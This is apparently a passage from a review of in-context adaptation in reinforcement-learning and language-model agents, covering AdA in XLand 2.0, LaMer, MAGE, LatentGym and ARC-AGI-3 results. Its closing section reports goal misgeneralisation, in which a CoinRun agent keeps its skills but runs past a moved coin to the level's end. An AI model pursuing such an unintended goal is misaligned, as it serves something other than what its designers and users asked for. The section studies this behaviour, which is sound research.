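In one puzzle, the agent showed something like adaptation within a single game. It had to place a purple cube near both a black and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart, which requires a row with purple in the middle. It repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds, it found the right arrangement and stopped moving the cubes.

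The agent did not receive the reward, so it must have recognised the solution from the images. Its training had prepared it for this, because one output of the network learned to predict which relations currently held. But it is unclear whether the agent was testing ideas about the puzzle, since rearranging objects at random and then checking for success would look the same. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it occurs consistently, and that intention is hard to pinpoint.

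An earlier stage of training may also have encouraged the rearranging. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. Stooke and colleagues introduced this scheme to make agents explore, and it rewards changing the state of the world for its own sake. Later generations could have learned the habit by imitating these agents, though no experiment tested this.

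The agent did not extend its experimenting to other players. In one task, a co-player followed the agent, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent could not see the co-player's goal, so it needed to notice how the co-player responded to its movements. It never earned any reward. After about 30 minutes of further training on an easier version, it succeeded there consistently, but the training changed its weights. The agent also fell into chasms it could not climb out of. Its training worlds had never contained such chasms. It sometimes built a ramp by throwing a slab against a ledge and freezing it in place, but it failed when a task required several ramps.

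### Hidden rules in XLand 2.0

The 2021 agents mostly had to carry out goals they could read in worlds whose rules they knew. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduces XLand 2.0, where production rules change how the world works from task to task. A production rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of new objects. When the condition holds, the objects that met it vanish and the new ones appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces them.

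To create a task, a program picks a goal and adds one to four rules that the agent must trigger in the right order to obtain the objects it needs. It then adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up essential objects and produce only useless ones. It also hides a random part of the rules. For example, it may reveal only that a rule exists, or which objects the rule involves but not what to do with them. The agent always sees the goal and, unlike the agents of 2021, receives its reward as an input.

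The AdA team estimates that this system can generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. Their variety is limited, because they all use the same three colours, four shapes and handful of relations. The agent never has to cope with a new kind of object or input.

### One task step by step

In Wrong Pair Disappears, a test task designed by hand, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there is none in the world. Two hidden rules apply to three of the objects, here called A, B and C:

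touch(A, B) → black cube

touch(C, B) → nothing

Bringing A and B together creates the cube. Bringing C and B together destroys both, so the agent can't make the cube until the next trial. The agent has to work out these rules in a landscape that blocks its view and contains drops it can't climb back up.

Suppose that A, B and C are the only objects and the agent has time to test every pair. If it starts with a random pair, it is equally likely to create the cube, to destroy two objects, or to see nothing happen. If nothing happens, it can pick one of the other two pairs. Its chance of getting the cube on the first trial is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. If it fails, it has found which pair to avoid and can safely test the other two on the next trial. An agent that remembers the first trial is certain to succeed by the second, while one that forgets it has a 1/2 chance on every trial.

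AdA behaved much like this in an example with 20-second trials. It ran into the dead end on the first trial and scored 0. On the second it made the cube and scored 13, and on the third it collected the objects more efficiently and scored 16.

As in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the agent loses no reward by exploring, because it earns none until the cube exists. The task therefore tests whether an agent uses what it has found out, but not whether it would give up reward to learn more.

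### How DeepMind trained the agent

AdA's training follows the same loop as that of Duan and colleagues. Each episode consists of one to six trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps. The world returns to the same starting state for each trial, except that the agent may face a different way. An agent can therefore improve by repeating a route that worked, without having learned the rule behind it. (XLand-MiniGrid, the small grid version described in the previous section, prevents this by moving the objects.)

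At every step, the network receives a camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and reward, and the number of trials left. A Transformer combines these with its record of the past 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials. The main single-player agent had 353 million weights, 169 million of them in the Transformer. Its training algorithm, Muesli, also teaches the network to predict rewards, future returns and its own actions up to four steps ahead.

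Large networks learned poorly without a teacher, so the AdA team first trained a small teacher network from scratch, with 23 million weights in its Transformer. For its first four billion training steps, AdA chose its own actions but also learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each action. After that, it learned from reward alone. Training the teacher took one week and training AdA took four, on 64 of Google's TPU chips. AdA was still improving after 100 billion steps.

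### A curriculum based on regret

The training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion that a program had generated in advance. As in 2021, most of them were too easy or too hard at any given time, and the AdA team used regret to choose among them. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a task and the return the agent actually gets:

regret(m) = G*(m) − G(m)

where m is the task, G* is the best possible return and G is the agent's. An impossible task has no regret, because even the best return is zero, and neither has a task that the agent already plays perfectly. Regret is high when the agent does badly on a task that is possible to do well.

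The best possible return is usually unknown, so the AdA team estimated regret from errors in the agent's own predictions. If v(h) is the return the network expects after history h, and v(h′) the return it expects one step later, the error is

|r + γv(h′) − v(h)|

Suppose the agent expects 10 more points, earns nothing on the next step and then expects only 4. Ignoring discounting, the error is 6. Large errors suggest that the agent does not yet understand the task. The size of the error is only a rough measure of this, since errors also tend to grow as an agent earns more reward. The AdA team used only errors from the last trial of an episode, because an agent that is still exploring is bound to make prediction errors.

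The program kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret. One time in five, it trained AdA on a task from the archive. Otherwise, it drew a new task from the pool and tested AdA on it without training. If the new task had a higher estimated regret than the lowest-ranked task in the archive, the program replaced that task with the new one. AdA's training tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although the program did not select for complexity. Forerunners of this approach include POET, which generates increasingly complex environments along with agents that can solve them, and PAIRED, which trains one network to generate tasks for another.

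### Results on held-out tasks

The AdA team tested the agent on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, whose landscapes and combinations of goal and rules were not in the training pool. To make scores comparable across tasks, they divided AdA's reward on the last trial of an episode by the best reward achieved by a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 means that AdA matched the fine-tuned version, which may still be far from perfect play.

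AdA improved with more trials on over 80 per cent of the tasks. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives the size of the improvement:

| Measure | One trial | 13th trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score reached on at least 80% of tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

This is strong evidence of in-context adaptation. In both columns the agent was on its final trial, with the same weights and the same starting state of the world, so the systematic difference was what it had in memory. But the scores do not show what AdA remembered. They combine tasks with hidden and visible rules, so some of the improvement may come from better routes and handling rather than from discovering rules.

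AdA kept improving beyond the six trials it had experienced in training, but stopped after 13. When the AdA team trained a smaller version on up to 24 trials and extended its memory, that version kept improving in episodes of more than 30 minutes. Extending only the memory did not help, because the agent had not learned to use the extra space.

AdA could also learn from demonstrations. In another test, the fine-tuned version played the first trial while AdA received the observations, and AdA then took over. AdA did better with the demonstration than without it at every number of trials, although it had never seen an expert play during training. It used demonstrations well when they showed short routes or solutions with one or two rules, but tended to remember only some of the steps in longer ones.

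The AdA team trained a second agent, with 533 million weights, on a mix of single-player tasks and two-player tasks with a shared goal. With more trials, it improved on almost 90 per cent of held-out two-player tasks. In one of these, a wall separated the players, and two copies of the agent learned over several trials to pass objects across it. Training rewarded them only for reaching the shared goal, not for dividing the work.

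### What kind of exploration this was

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls AdA's exploration "hypothesis-driven". The evidence is mainly recordings in which the agent tries one combination of objects after another and then keeps using the one that works. This is clearly more organised than random movement, but the recordings can't show whether the network represents possible rules and chooses actions to tell them apart. A learned habit of trying new pairs would produce much the same behaviour in Wrong Pair Disappears.

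The first section described a stricter test for deliberate exploration, which is to vary the number of remaining trials. AdA received this number as an input. If it gave up early reward to learn more, it should score lower on the first trial of an eight-trial episode than in a one-trial episode. The two scores were almost identical across the whole test set.

The AdA team offers two explanations. The best policy may be the same in both cases, as in Wrong Pair Disappears, where the agent can explore without losing reward. Or the training may have discouraged giving up immediate reward for information. AdA's training did count rewards from later trials, contrary to the description in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, but it gave them less weight the later they came. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward one 20-second trial later would count for only 22 per cent of its value. AdA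 may therefore have learned to use information without learning to give up reward to get it.

### The comparison with people

The claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people comes from a study with 100 players and 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to get used to the controls and production rules. Each then played every test task once, with between one and eight trials, which gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

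Many of these tasks test specific abilities. In Two Doors, which resembles the left-or-right example from earlier sections, the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one of them per trial. In Push, Don't Lift, picking up any object destroys it, so the player has to move objects by walking into them.

People and AdA both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as people's. But the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, while AdA saw a much coarser image. People also had unlimited time before each trial to read the goal and any visible rules. The AdA team measured both sets of scores against a fine-tuned version of AdA, which showed what such an agent could achieve, not what a person could. To allow for such differences, the team also rescaled the scores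 of people and AdA separately, and AdA still improved at least as quickly as people did.

The study therefore supports a claim about how many trials AdA and people need on these tasks, but not about their general ability. AdA also began with far more experience of XLand, since its 100 billion training steps correspond to at least a century of continuous play, while the people had 23 practice tasks and whatever they knew from ordinary life.

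This ordinary knowledge gave people an advantage in Spacer Tool. The player has to bring two objects close together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. People solved this task and AdA did not. Situations that call for a tool are extremely rare in XLand. AdA still failed after a successful human demonstration, and even the version fine-tuned on the hand-made tasks could not solve it. AdA did solve a version of Small Workstation with all rules visible that people failed, probably because it requires very precise handling of objects near the edge of a plateau.

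### Which ingredients mattered

The AdA team also trained many agents that differed in only one respect, a method known as ablation. Attention, in the first row below, lets a network look up individual steps from its past.

| Ingredient | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Transformer, recurrent network with attention, plain recurrent network | The Transformer did best and the recurrent network with attention came close, but the plain one failed to adapt |
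| Choice of tasks | Estimated regret, a filter like that of 2021, uniform sampling | Both selection methods did much better than uniform sampling, and regret was best, especially over many trials |
| Network size | 6 to 265 million Transformer weights | Larger networks did better, especially over many trials |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, especially over many trials |
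| Teacher | A large network with and without a teacher | Without a teacher, the large network did worse than one about a tenth of its size |

The most direct evidence that variety is not enough comes from comparing ways to choose tasks. An agent trained on tasks sampled uniformly adapted much less well than agents whose tasks were chosen more selectively from the same enormous pool. A varied pool is of limited use if most of the tasks an agent gets from it are too hard or too easy.

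The first row shows that the network also matters. Recurrent networks can learn to adapt, as they did in the small mazes of Duan and colleagues, but the plain version here failed with long trials, 3D images and many objects, at least with the training it received. In LocoFormer, the walking policy from the previous section, a recurrent network similarly fell behind a transformer.

The larger networks performed better after the same number of training steps, but each step took more computation. For a fixed amount of computation, including that used to run the agents to collect experience, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer weights and then declined.

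Longer memories helped even when a shorter one could hold the whole episode. An episode of five trials lasts at most 1,500 steps, yet extending the memory from 1,800 steps to 4,200 improved performance on the fifth trial. The AdA team attributes this to how the Transformer stores the past. These memory lengths include steps whose information reaches the network only indirectly, through several layers, and the network can more easily use steps that it can look up directly.

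The AdA team ran each version in these comparisons with only one set of random starting weights. They justify this with a separate check on five copies of a smaller AdA with different starting weights. The standard deviation of the median score was at most 0.04, considerably smaller than the reported differences. Using one run is reasonable when training works reliably. But Lange and Sprekeler, like Gibson and colleagues, found that starting weights decide the outcome when a setting is close to the boundary between learning to adapt and not learning to. We can't tell from a single run whether the plain recurrent network or the large network without a teacher was close to that boundary.

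### How far the experiments varied diversity

One of the two ablations on the training tasks compares a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, with the main pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. A game here is a goal together with its production rules. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, especially the tasks on which agents scored lowest. The larger pool helped a larger network more than a smaller network, which suggests that the larger network was more prone to memorising the smaller pool. This is consistent with Gibson and colleagues, who found that networks with more capacity can memorise more tasks.

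Both agents can have seen only a fraction of the tasks in their pools. Each task that the program chose for training ran for at least 30 trials of at least 75 steps, so even the 100 billion steps of the main run had room for at most about 44 million different tasks, less than a quarter of the smaller pool. The agents differed in how often they saw the same worlds and games again. Since the larger pool had both more worlds and more games, the comparison can't show which mattered.

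The other ablation varied the complexity of the worlds. The AdA team trained agents of several sizes on 50,000 games, either in 4,000 varied landscapes or in one empty room with 5,000 different arrangements of objects. Performance in the empty room began to fall once the Transformer had more than 42 million weights, but in the varied landscapes it kept rising up to at least 75 million. The team concludes that simple worlds can limit the benefit of larger networks. However, it acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of the worlds from that of the agents' teachers, which also differed. The teacher for the empty room came from a line of more than six generations that began in the original XLand. Each group was also tested on its own kind of world, so the result does not show that varied landscapes make an agent better at discovering rules.

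Even the smallest pool in these experiments had 50,000 games, more tasks than most of the prediction networks discussed earlier needed before they began to generalise. The results show that widening an already vast range of tasks helps, but not what an agent would learn from 10 or 1,000 games, or whether adaptation would appear gradually or at a threshold.

The experiments also don't show how much of the adaptation comes from task variety and how much from training over several trials. The AdA team trained a comparison agent on single-trial episodes, and AdA did just as well on its first trial, so learning to adapt did not hurt its initial performance. But the team reported only the comparison agent's zero-shot score. Its score after several trials would have shown whether varied tasks lead to adaptation when training does not reward improvement from one trial to the next. A version of AdA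 that always saw all the rules would have shown how much the adaptation depends on hidden variation.

### Work since 2025

Follow-up work since 2025 seems to have relied on XLand-MiniGrid instead of repeating AdA's training at full scale. The benchmark's small grid worlds should take little enough compute for researchers to train agents on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 rule sets, with several sets of starting weights for each, but recent studies have used it for other purposes.

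*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write reward machines, which divide a task into stages so that an agent can earn reward along the way. Its tests include 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks of medium difficulty. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program uses the hidden goal and rules stored in the simulator to compute the exact sequence of steps that solves each task. It turns these steps into text, which the agent's network learns from in addition to the reward. Both methods add information to the training about how to solve a task, whereas AdA and its teacher had to learn this from reward. They extend the XLand approach and do not test whether AdA's results would hold up in a second full-scale run.

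## Language-model agents trained in many environments

AdA, like most of the agents discussed so far, started with no knowledge of any task, so its ability to adapt had to come from its training. A language-model agent starts from a network that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text. This network often does better on a task when its prompt contains a few worked examples or the record of a failed attempt, even though its weights don't change. The question for these agents is how much additional training across environments improves this ability to adapt.

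In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first tried Reflexion on Qwen3-4B, a small language model with four billion weights. Reflexion is a prompting method in which the model writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads its notes before the next one. The model could follow the instruction to reflect, but gained little from doing so. In Minesweeper, it won 5.5 per cent of games on the first attempt and only 9.8 per cent within three. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that matches a request, success rose from 2.7 to 3.5 per cent.

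### Credit for later attempts

Jiang and colleagues then trained the same model with a method called LaMer, which adapts the training loop of Duan and colleagues to language models:

1. The agent attempts a task over many turns, reading a text description of the situation and writing its next action.
2. If the attempt fails, a prompt asks the agent to write a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
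3. The agent tries the same task again from the same starting state, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. To save space, the context can leave out part of this record.
4. The episode ends when the agent succeeds or has used up its three trials. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the return of the whole episode.

An action in trial n gets credit for

Gₙ = gₙ + δgₙ₊₁ + δ²gₙ₊₂ + …

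where gₙ is the return from the rest of that trial, the later terms are the returns of the trials that follow, and δ is a discount factor between trials. With δ = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. Jiang and colleagues normally used 0.6.

The choice of δ can decide whether exploration is worthwhile. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, and one agent never explores and has a 40 per cent chance of success on every trial. Another uses its whole first trial to explore, then has a 90 per cent chance on each later trial. With δ = 0.6, the expected return is 0.60 for the agent that never explores and 0.57 for the explorer. With δ = 0.9, it is 0.73 for the agent that never explores and 0.88 for the explorer. Jiang and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best in WebShop and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Higher values worked better in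 Minesweeper, where most of the board starts out hidden.

LaMer's memory consists of written reflections that people can read, whereas the maze agent of Duan and colleagues had to learn what to store in 256 numbers. But LaMer's developers built part of the learning procedure themselves by asking the model for a diagnosis and a plan. LaMer is therefore weak evidence that varied tasks produce adaptation on their own. It is better evidence that reward across attempts can strengthen an ability a pretrained model already has.

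### What LaMer gained

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one trial and within three. GiGPO is the strongest of the four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods compared. To keep the amount of experience equal, Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary methods 24 independent attempts at each training task and gave LaMer eight series of three attempts each.

| Method | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
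|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Ordinary training (GiGPO) | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning of either kind. LaMer added a much larger benefit from second and third attempts. In Minesweeper and WebShop, it did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt, as one would expect of an agent that gives up some early reward for information. But AdA did no worse on its first trial than an agent trained on single trials.

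But success within three attempts can also rise without any learning, because the agent tries something different each time. If all Minesweeper boards were equally hard and LaMer had an independent 44.1 per cent chance on each attempt, it would win 82.5 per cent of games within three, more than the 74.4 per cent it won. Boards do differ in difficulty, so the figure for an agent that learns nothing would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the table. LaMer's behaviour was also more varied than that of the ordinarily trained agents, which tended to repeat nearly the same moves. This variety could explain both the weaker first attempt and part of the later gain. Erasing the record between attempts would show how much of the gain depends on memory.

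Sokoban is an odd case because the whole puzzle is visible from the start, so a failed attempt reveals no hidden facts about it. The agent can still learn from the attempt that a plan doesn't work, such as pushing a box into a corner. This resembles the guessing example of Ghosh and colleagues, where memory helps an agent rule out answers it has already tried.

LaMer also kept its lead on tasks that differed from its training. When Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban or mines to Minesweeper, both LaMer and the ordinarily trained agent did worse, but LaMer remained ahead at every level of difficulty. They also trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, to pick up, look at, clean and heat objects, and held out two other kinds of chore, cooling an object and handling two objects. They report that ordinary training raised success on the familiar chores by more than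 20 percentage points over prompting but did not carry over well to the new ones, while LaMer did better on both. The new chores are only modestly different, since cooling an object takes much the same steps as heating one, in the same house with the same commands.

### Learning an opponent's habits

A LaMer agent mostly has to discover facts about the world, such as where the mines are, but an agent may also have to discover another player's habits. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B against a pool of opponents in noughts and crosses and in Kuhn poker, a poker game with only three cards. Each opponent had a fixed strategy. Some used a search program, some preferred certain patterns, and others moved at random or bet cautiously or aggressively. The agent played three games in a row against the same opponent and had to infer its style from its moves.

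MAGE also changes the reward. Each trial counts only for its improvement on the one before, so the total over three trials is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Without discounting, an agent that loses twice and then wins earns as much as one that wins every time, so early experiments don't lower its return. This reward scheme serves the same purpose as the separate exploring policy in *First-Explore, then Exploit*. Yang and colleagues discounted later trials by a factor of 0.6, so an extra point in the first trial adds 1 to the return and subtracts only 0.6 through the second. The agent therefore still has some reason to play well from the start.

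Some opponents are harder to beat than others, so comparing results with an average over all opponents could make good play against a strong one look like failure. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the agent's results only with other games against the same opponent.

By the final trial, MAGE had succeeded in 67.2 per cent of episodes of noughts and crosses against a search program, compared with 60.2 per cent for LaMer and 41.4 per cent for GiGPO. Training could add little in Kuhn poker, where the untrained model with simple prompting managed 64.8 per cent. MAGE and GiGPO both reached the theoretical maximum of 65.6 per cent. MAGE was also ahead in the single-player tasks. In WebShop it reached 100 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for GiGPO and 70.3 per cent for LaMer.

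In this comparison, LaMer did worse than ordinary training in both WebShop and Sokoban, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. Among other differences between the two experiments, Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, while Jiang and colleagues switched this off. The advantage of training across attempts evidently depends on such details.

The results on unseen opponents hardly test Yang and colleagues' conclusion that MAGE has learned a general logic of adaptation and not just patterns from its training. In noughts and crosses, MAGE drew every game against a stronger version of the search program, but two careful players always draw, so a fixed strategy could do the same. In Kuhn poker, the unseen opponent came from an algorithm that approximates equilibrium play, which by definition has no weaknesses to exploit. A better test would use new opponents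 with distinct weaknesses, so that the best reply to one loses against another.

### Hidden structure shared by a series of games

With ordinary benchmarks, researchers often can't tell why an agent fails to improve. There may have been nothing to learn, or the agent may have missed what there was or failed to use it. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) provides seven text environments in which the experimenter controls exactly what there is to learn. An agent plays a series of different games that share a hidden regularity. Its weights stay fixed, and its history is kept in its context.

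In one environment, the agent has to guess a whole number between 1 and 1,000. Halving the range with each guess finds the number in at most ten guesses, but the number is always either 137 or 793. An agent that notices this can finish every later game in one or two guesses. The experimenter can make the pattern harder to find by drawing the number from a larger hidden set, or less useful by narrowing the range the agent is given. For example, knowing that the answer is one of ten numbers saves few guesses if the range contains only 100.

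Mittal and colleagues also devised a way to separate exploration from the use of what it finds. One agent plays the first K games, and then another takes over with the complete record and plays the rest. Let R(A → B) be the reward in the remaining games when A plays first and B finishes. Then

exploration gain of B over A = R(B → C) − R(A → C)

exploitation gain of B over A = R(C → B) − R(C → A)

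where C is the same agent in both terms, either A or B. If an untrained model does better with a trained model's record than with its own, the trained model has left it more useful evidence. This is a clearer measure than total reward, which mixes the two abilities. It is not perfect, however, because the record also contains examples of good play, and the second agent may copy these without understanding the regularity.

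Mittal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though stronger models have since overtaken them. The models failed in three ways, even with simple regularities. Sometimes a model never looked for a connection between the games, and sometimes it identified one but did not act on it reliably. When the prompt described the regularity, a model could rely on it so heavily that it played the game itself badly.

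Training the agent on whole series of games reduced these problems. The improvement carried over to new regularities and to environments it had not trained in, which suggests that it had partly learned a general habit of looking for shared structure. Both exploration and exploitation improved, and which improved more depended on the environment. These results are better evidence for a transferable way of learning than LaMer's results on new chores, because the experimenters knew what the agent had to discover in each case.

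The agent transferred more robustly when, during training, it was told only whether it had succeeded in each game than when it was also shown the correct answer. Mittal and colleagues found this counterintuitive, but it fits the earlier finding that agents have less reason to adapt when they can see differences that would otherwise be hidden. An agent that always sees the answer afterwards has less need to find evidence for itself, and may do badly when the answer isn't shown.

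### From one environment to another

Few of these experiments test an agent far from its training environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did so by training a language model in one environment and testing it in five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting objects as in Minecraft (TextCraft), and following instructions in a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the changes in average score, in percentage points, for a model with seven billion weights.

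| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in environments where it had trained and a little over 3 in others, but the effect on other environments varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, perhaps because both involve writing search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered it to 10.3. The agent may have come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI, unlike WebShop, provides at every step. Xi and colleagues likewise link poor transfer to differences in background knowledge, observations and available actions.

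Generalisation within an environment was much better. When the same model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Agents also needed fewer turns after training. In BabyAI, a smaller model's average fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Xi and colleagues describe this as more efficient exploration, but an agent that has learned how an environment works may have less to explore.

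These scores come from separate attempts with no memory carried between them, so they measure zero-shot performance. They do not show whether training in one environment helps an agent learn another faster. Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments, either one after another or mixed. Models trained in sequence kept most of their earlier skill while improving in new environments, and mixed training gave the best overall balance. But five environments are too few to show how transfer grows as more are added.

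Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that this number is what researchers should increase. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers an argument and a classification but no new experiment. It distinguishes three ways to enlarge an agent's training:

- Trajectory scaling adds more attempts at the same tasks.
- Task scaling adds new goals, constraints and starting points under the same rules. New shopping requests in WebShop are an example.
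- Environment scaling changes the rules themselves, including the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two mainly make an agent better in worlds whose rules it already knows. If the rules change, a fixed strategy will often fail, and the agent has to infer the new rules from experience. The hidden production rules of XLand 2.0 are a narrow form of environment scaling, since the controls and camera view stay the same.

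To decide whether two environments E and E′ really differ, they propose a distance:

d(E, E′) = max_π D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′))

where z is everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, π is a policy from some set of test policies, and D measures how far two probability distributions are apart. If the distance is zero, none of these policies can reveal a difference, however much the underlying code differs. This is a useful check against counting the same world many times. But a positive distance does not mean that an agent has to adapt, since even rooms that differ only in wall colour count as different environments. A measure of useful variety would also have to ask whether one policy can do well in all of them.

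Xi and colleagues found that training in one environment transfers poorly to others, which supports the diagnosis of Zhang and colleagues. Their results do not yet support the remedy, because they do not show that training in 1,000 environments would transfer well. Showing that would take a series of experiments like those with AnyMDP, varying only the number of environments and keeping the total amount of training fixed.

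Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to produce so many environments. A program can generate rules that developers can check. A generative world model, a network that simulates a world in response to actions, can offer more variety, but with less certainty that the rules are consistent. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a version of Gemini that plays 3D video games from the screen image, using keyboard and mouse actions. This agent followed instructions in games outside its training more successfully than its predecessor, and could also act in worlds generated by Genie 3, a generative world model.

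SIMA 2 transferred what it learned across quite different worlds, but people told it what to do, so it did not have to discover its goal. Because it started from Gemini, some of its success in new games may come from pretraining rather than from the games it trained on. SIMA 2 also improved in new games by practising on tasks that Gemini proposed and scored, but this practice was used for further training, which changed its weights.

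### Games with unstated rules and goals

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize (2026) released in March, comes closer to testing in-context adaptation. It consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned to increasingly hard levels. At launch, the best AI systems scored 0.26 per cent.

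People can complete all the games, but the score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. By this measure, the average human tester would score about 48 per cent on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The models receive only the current picture as text and the level number, with no information about how they will be scored.

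A low score could reflect the test software rather than the model's ability to learn. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly and found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to interpret the game again before each move. In long games, the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

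In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* made the same comparison with a stronger model on private games. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the other setup, the software preserved the model's reasoning between actions and condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
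| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different levels of effort, but the difference is large in every row. It shrinks from about 60 points at medium effort to 36 at maximum, perhaps because a model that thinks longer before each action can reconstruct more of the reasoning it has lost. Keeping the reasoning also reduced the cost of the test at maximum effort from $26,000 to about $17,000.

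Both setups used the same model weights and games, so the comparison isolates the effect of memory, much like wiping the memory of OpenAI's robot hand. The intervention was milder here because the model still had its notes. AdA also did better with a longer memory, but its team trained a separate agent for each memory length. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that the same trained model can look like a poor or an excellent learner depending on what the surrounding software lets it remember.

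ARC Prize also reported that the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning its moves. On 96 per cent of levels, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Because the rules appear in the model's own text, they are more direct evidence of a learned model of the task than the recordings of AdA, although written reasoning need not match everything that determines a network's actions.

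Other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* list 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for a version of Gemini 4 and 100 for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. These high scores depend on the setup. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with its reasoning kept but 70.3 in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2. Another version of Gemini 4 fell from 97.5 to 49.8. Memory still matters a great deal, but the best models now do well even with notes alone.

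ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of problems. ARC Prize points out that every game has fixed goals and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An agent therefore never has to judge whether a surprising outcome came from chance or from a rule it has misunderstood, as it would in a bandit problem.

The scores also can't show what produced this ability. Between March and September 2026, the best score rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent. Larger networks, better reasoning, training in more varied environments, or practice on similar puzzle games could each have contributed. The developers don't publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't compare models that differ only in how varied those tasks were.

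## What goals the adaptive agents pursue

In-context adaptation changes how an agent reaches a goal, but not where the goal comes from. AdA's designers supply the reward and the goal, which is written by a program. For example, XLand 2.0 can hide the rules for making a black cube, so that AdA has to discover by trial and error how to make one, but it always shows AdA that the goal is to hold one.

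Other agents get their goals differently. Duan and colleagues' maze agent had to reach a target in every maze, so training could build that goal into the weights. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out what counts as winning. This is harder than AdA's problem, but the game's designers still chose the winning condition.

Designers choose the reward, but training determines the policy. Several policies may earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere, so an agent can pursue a goal that nobody intended.

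### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

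An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

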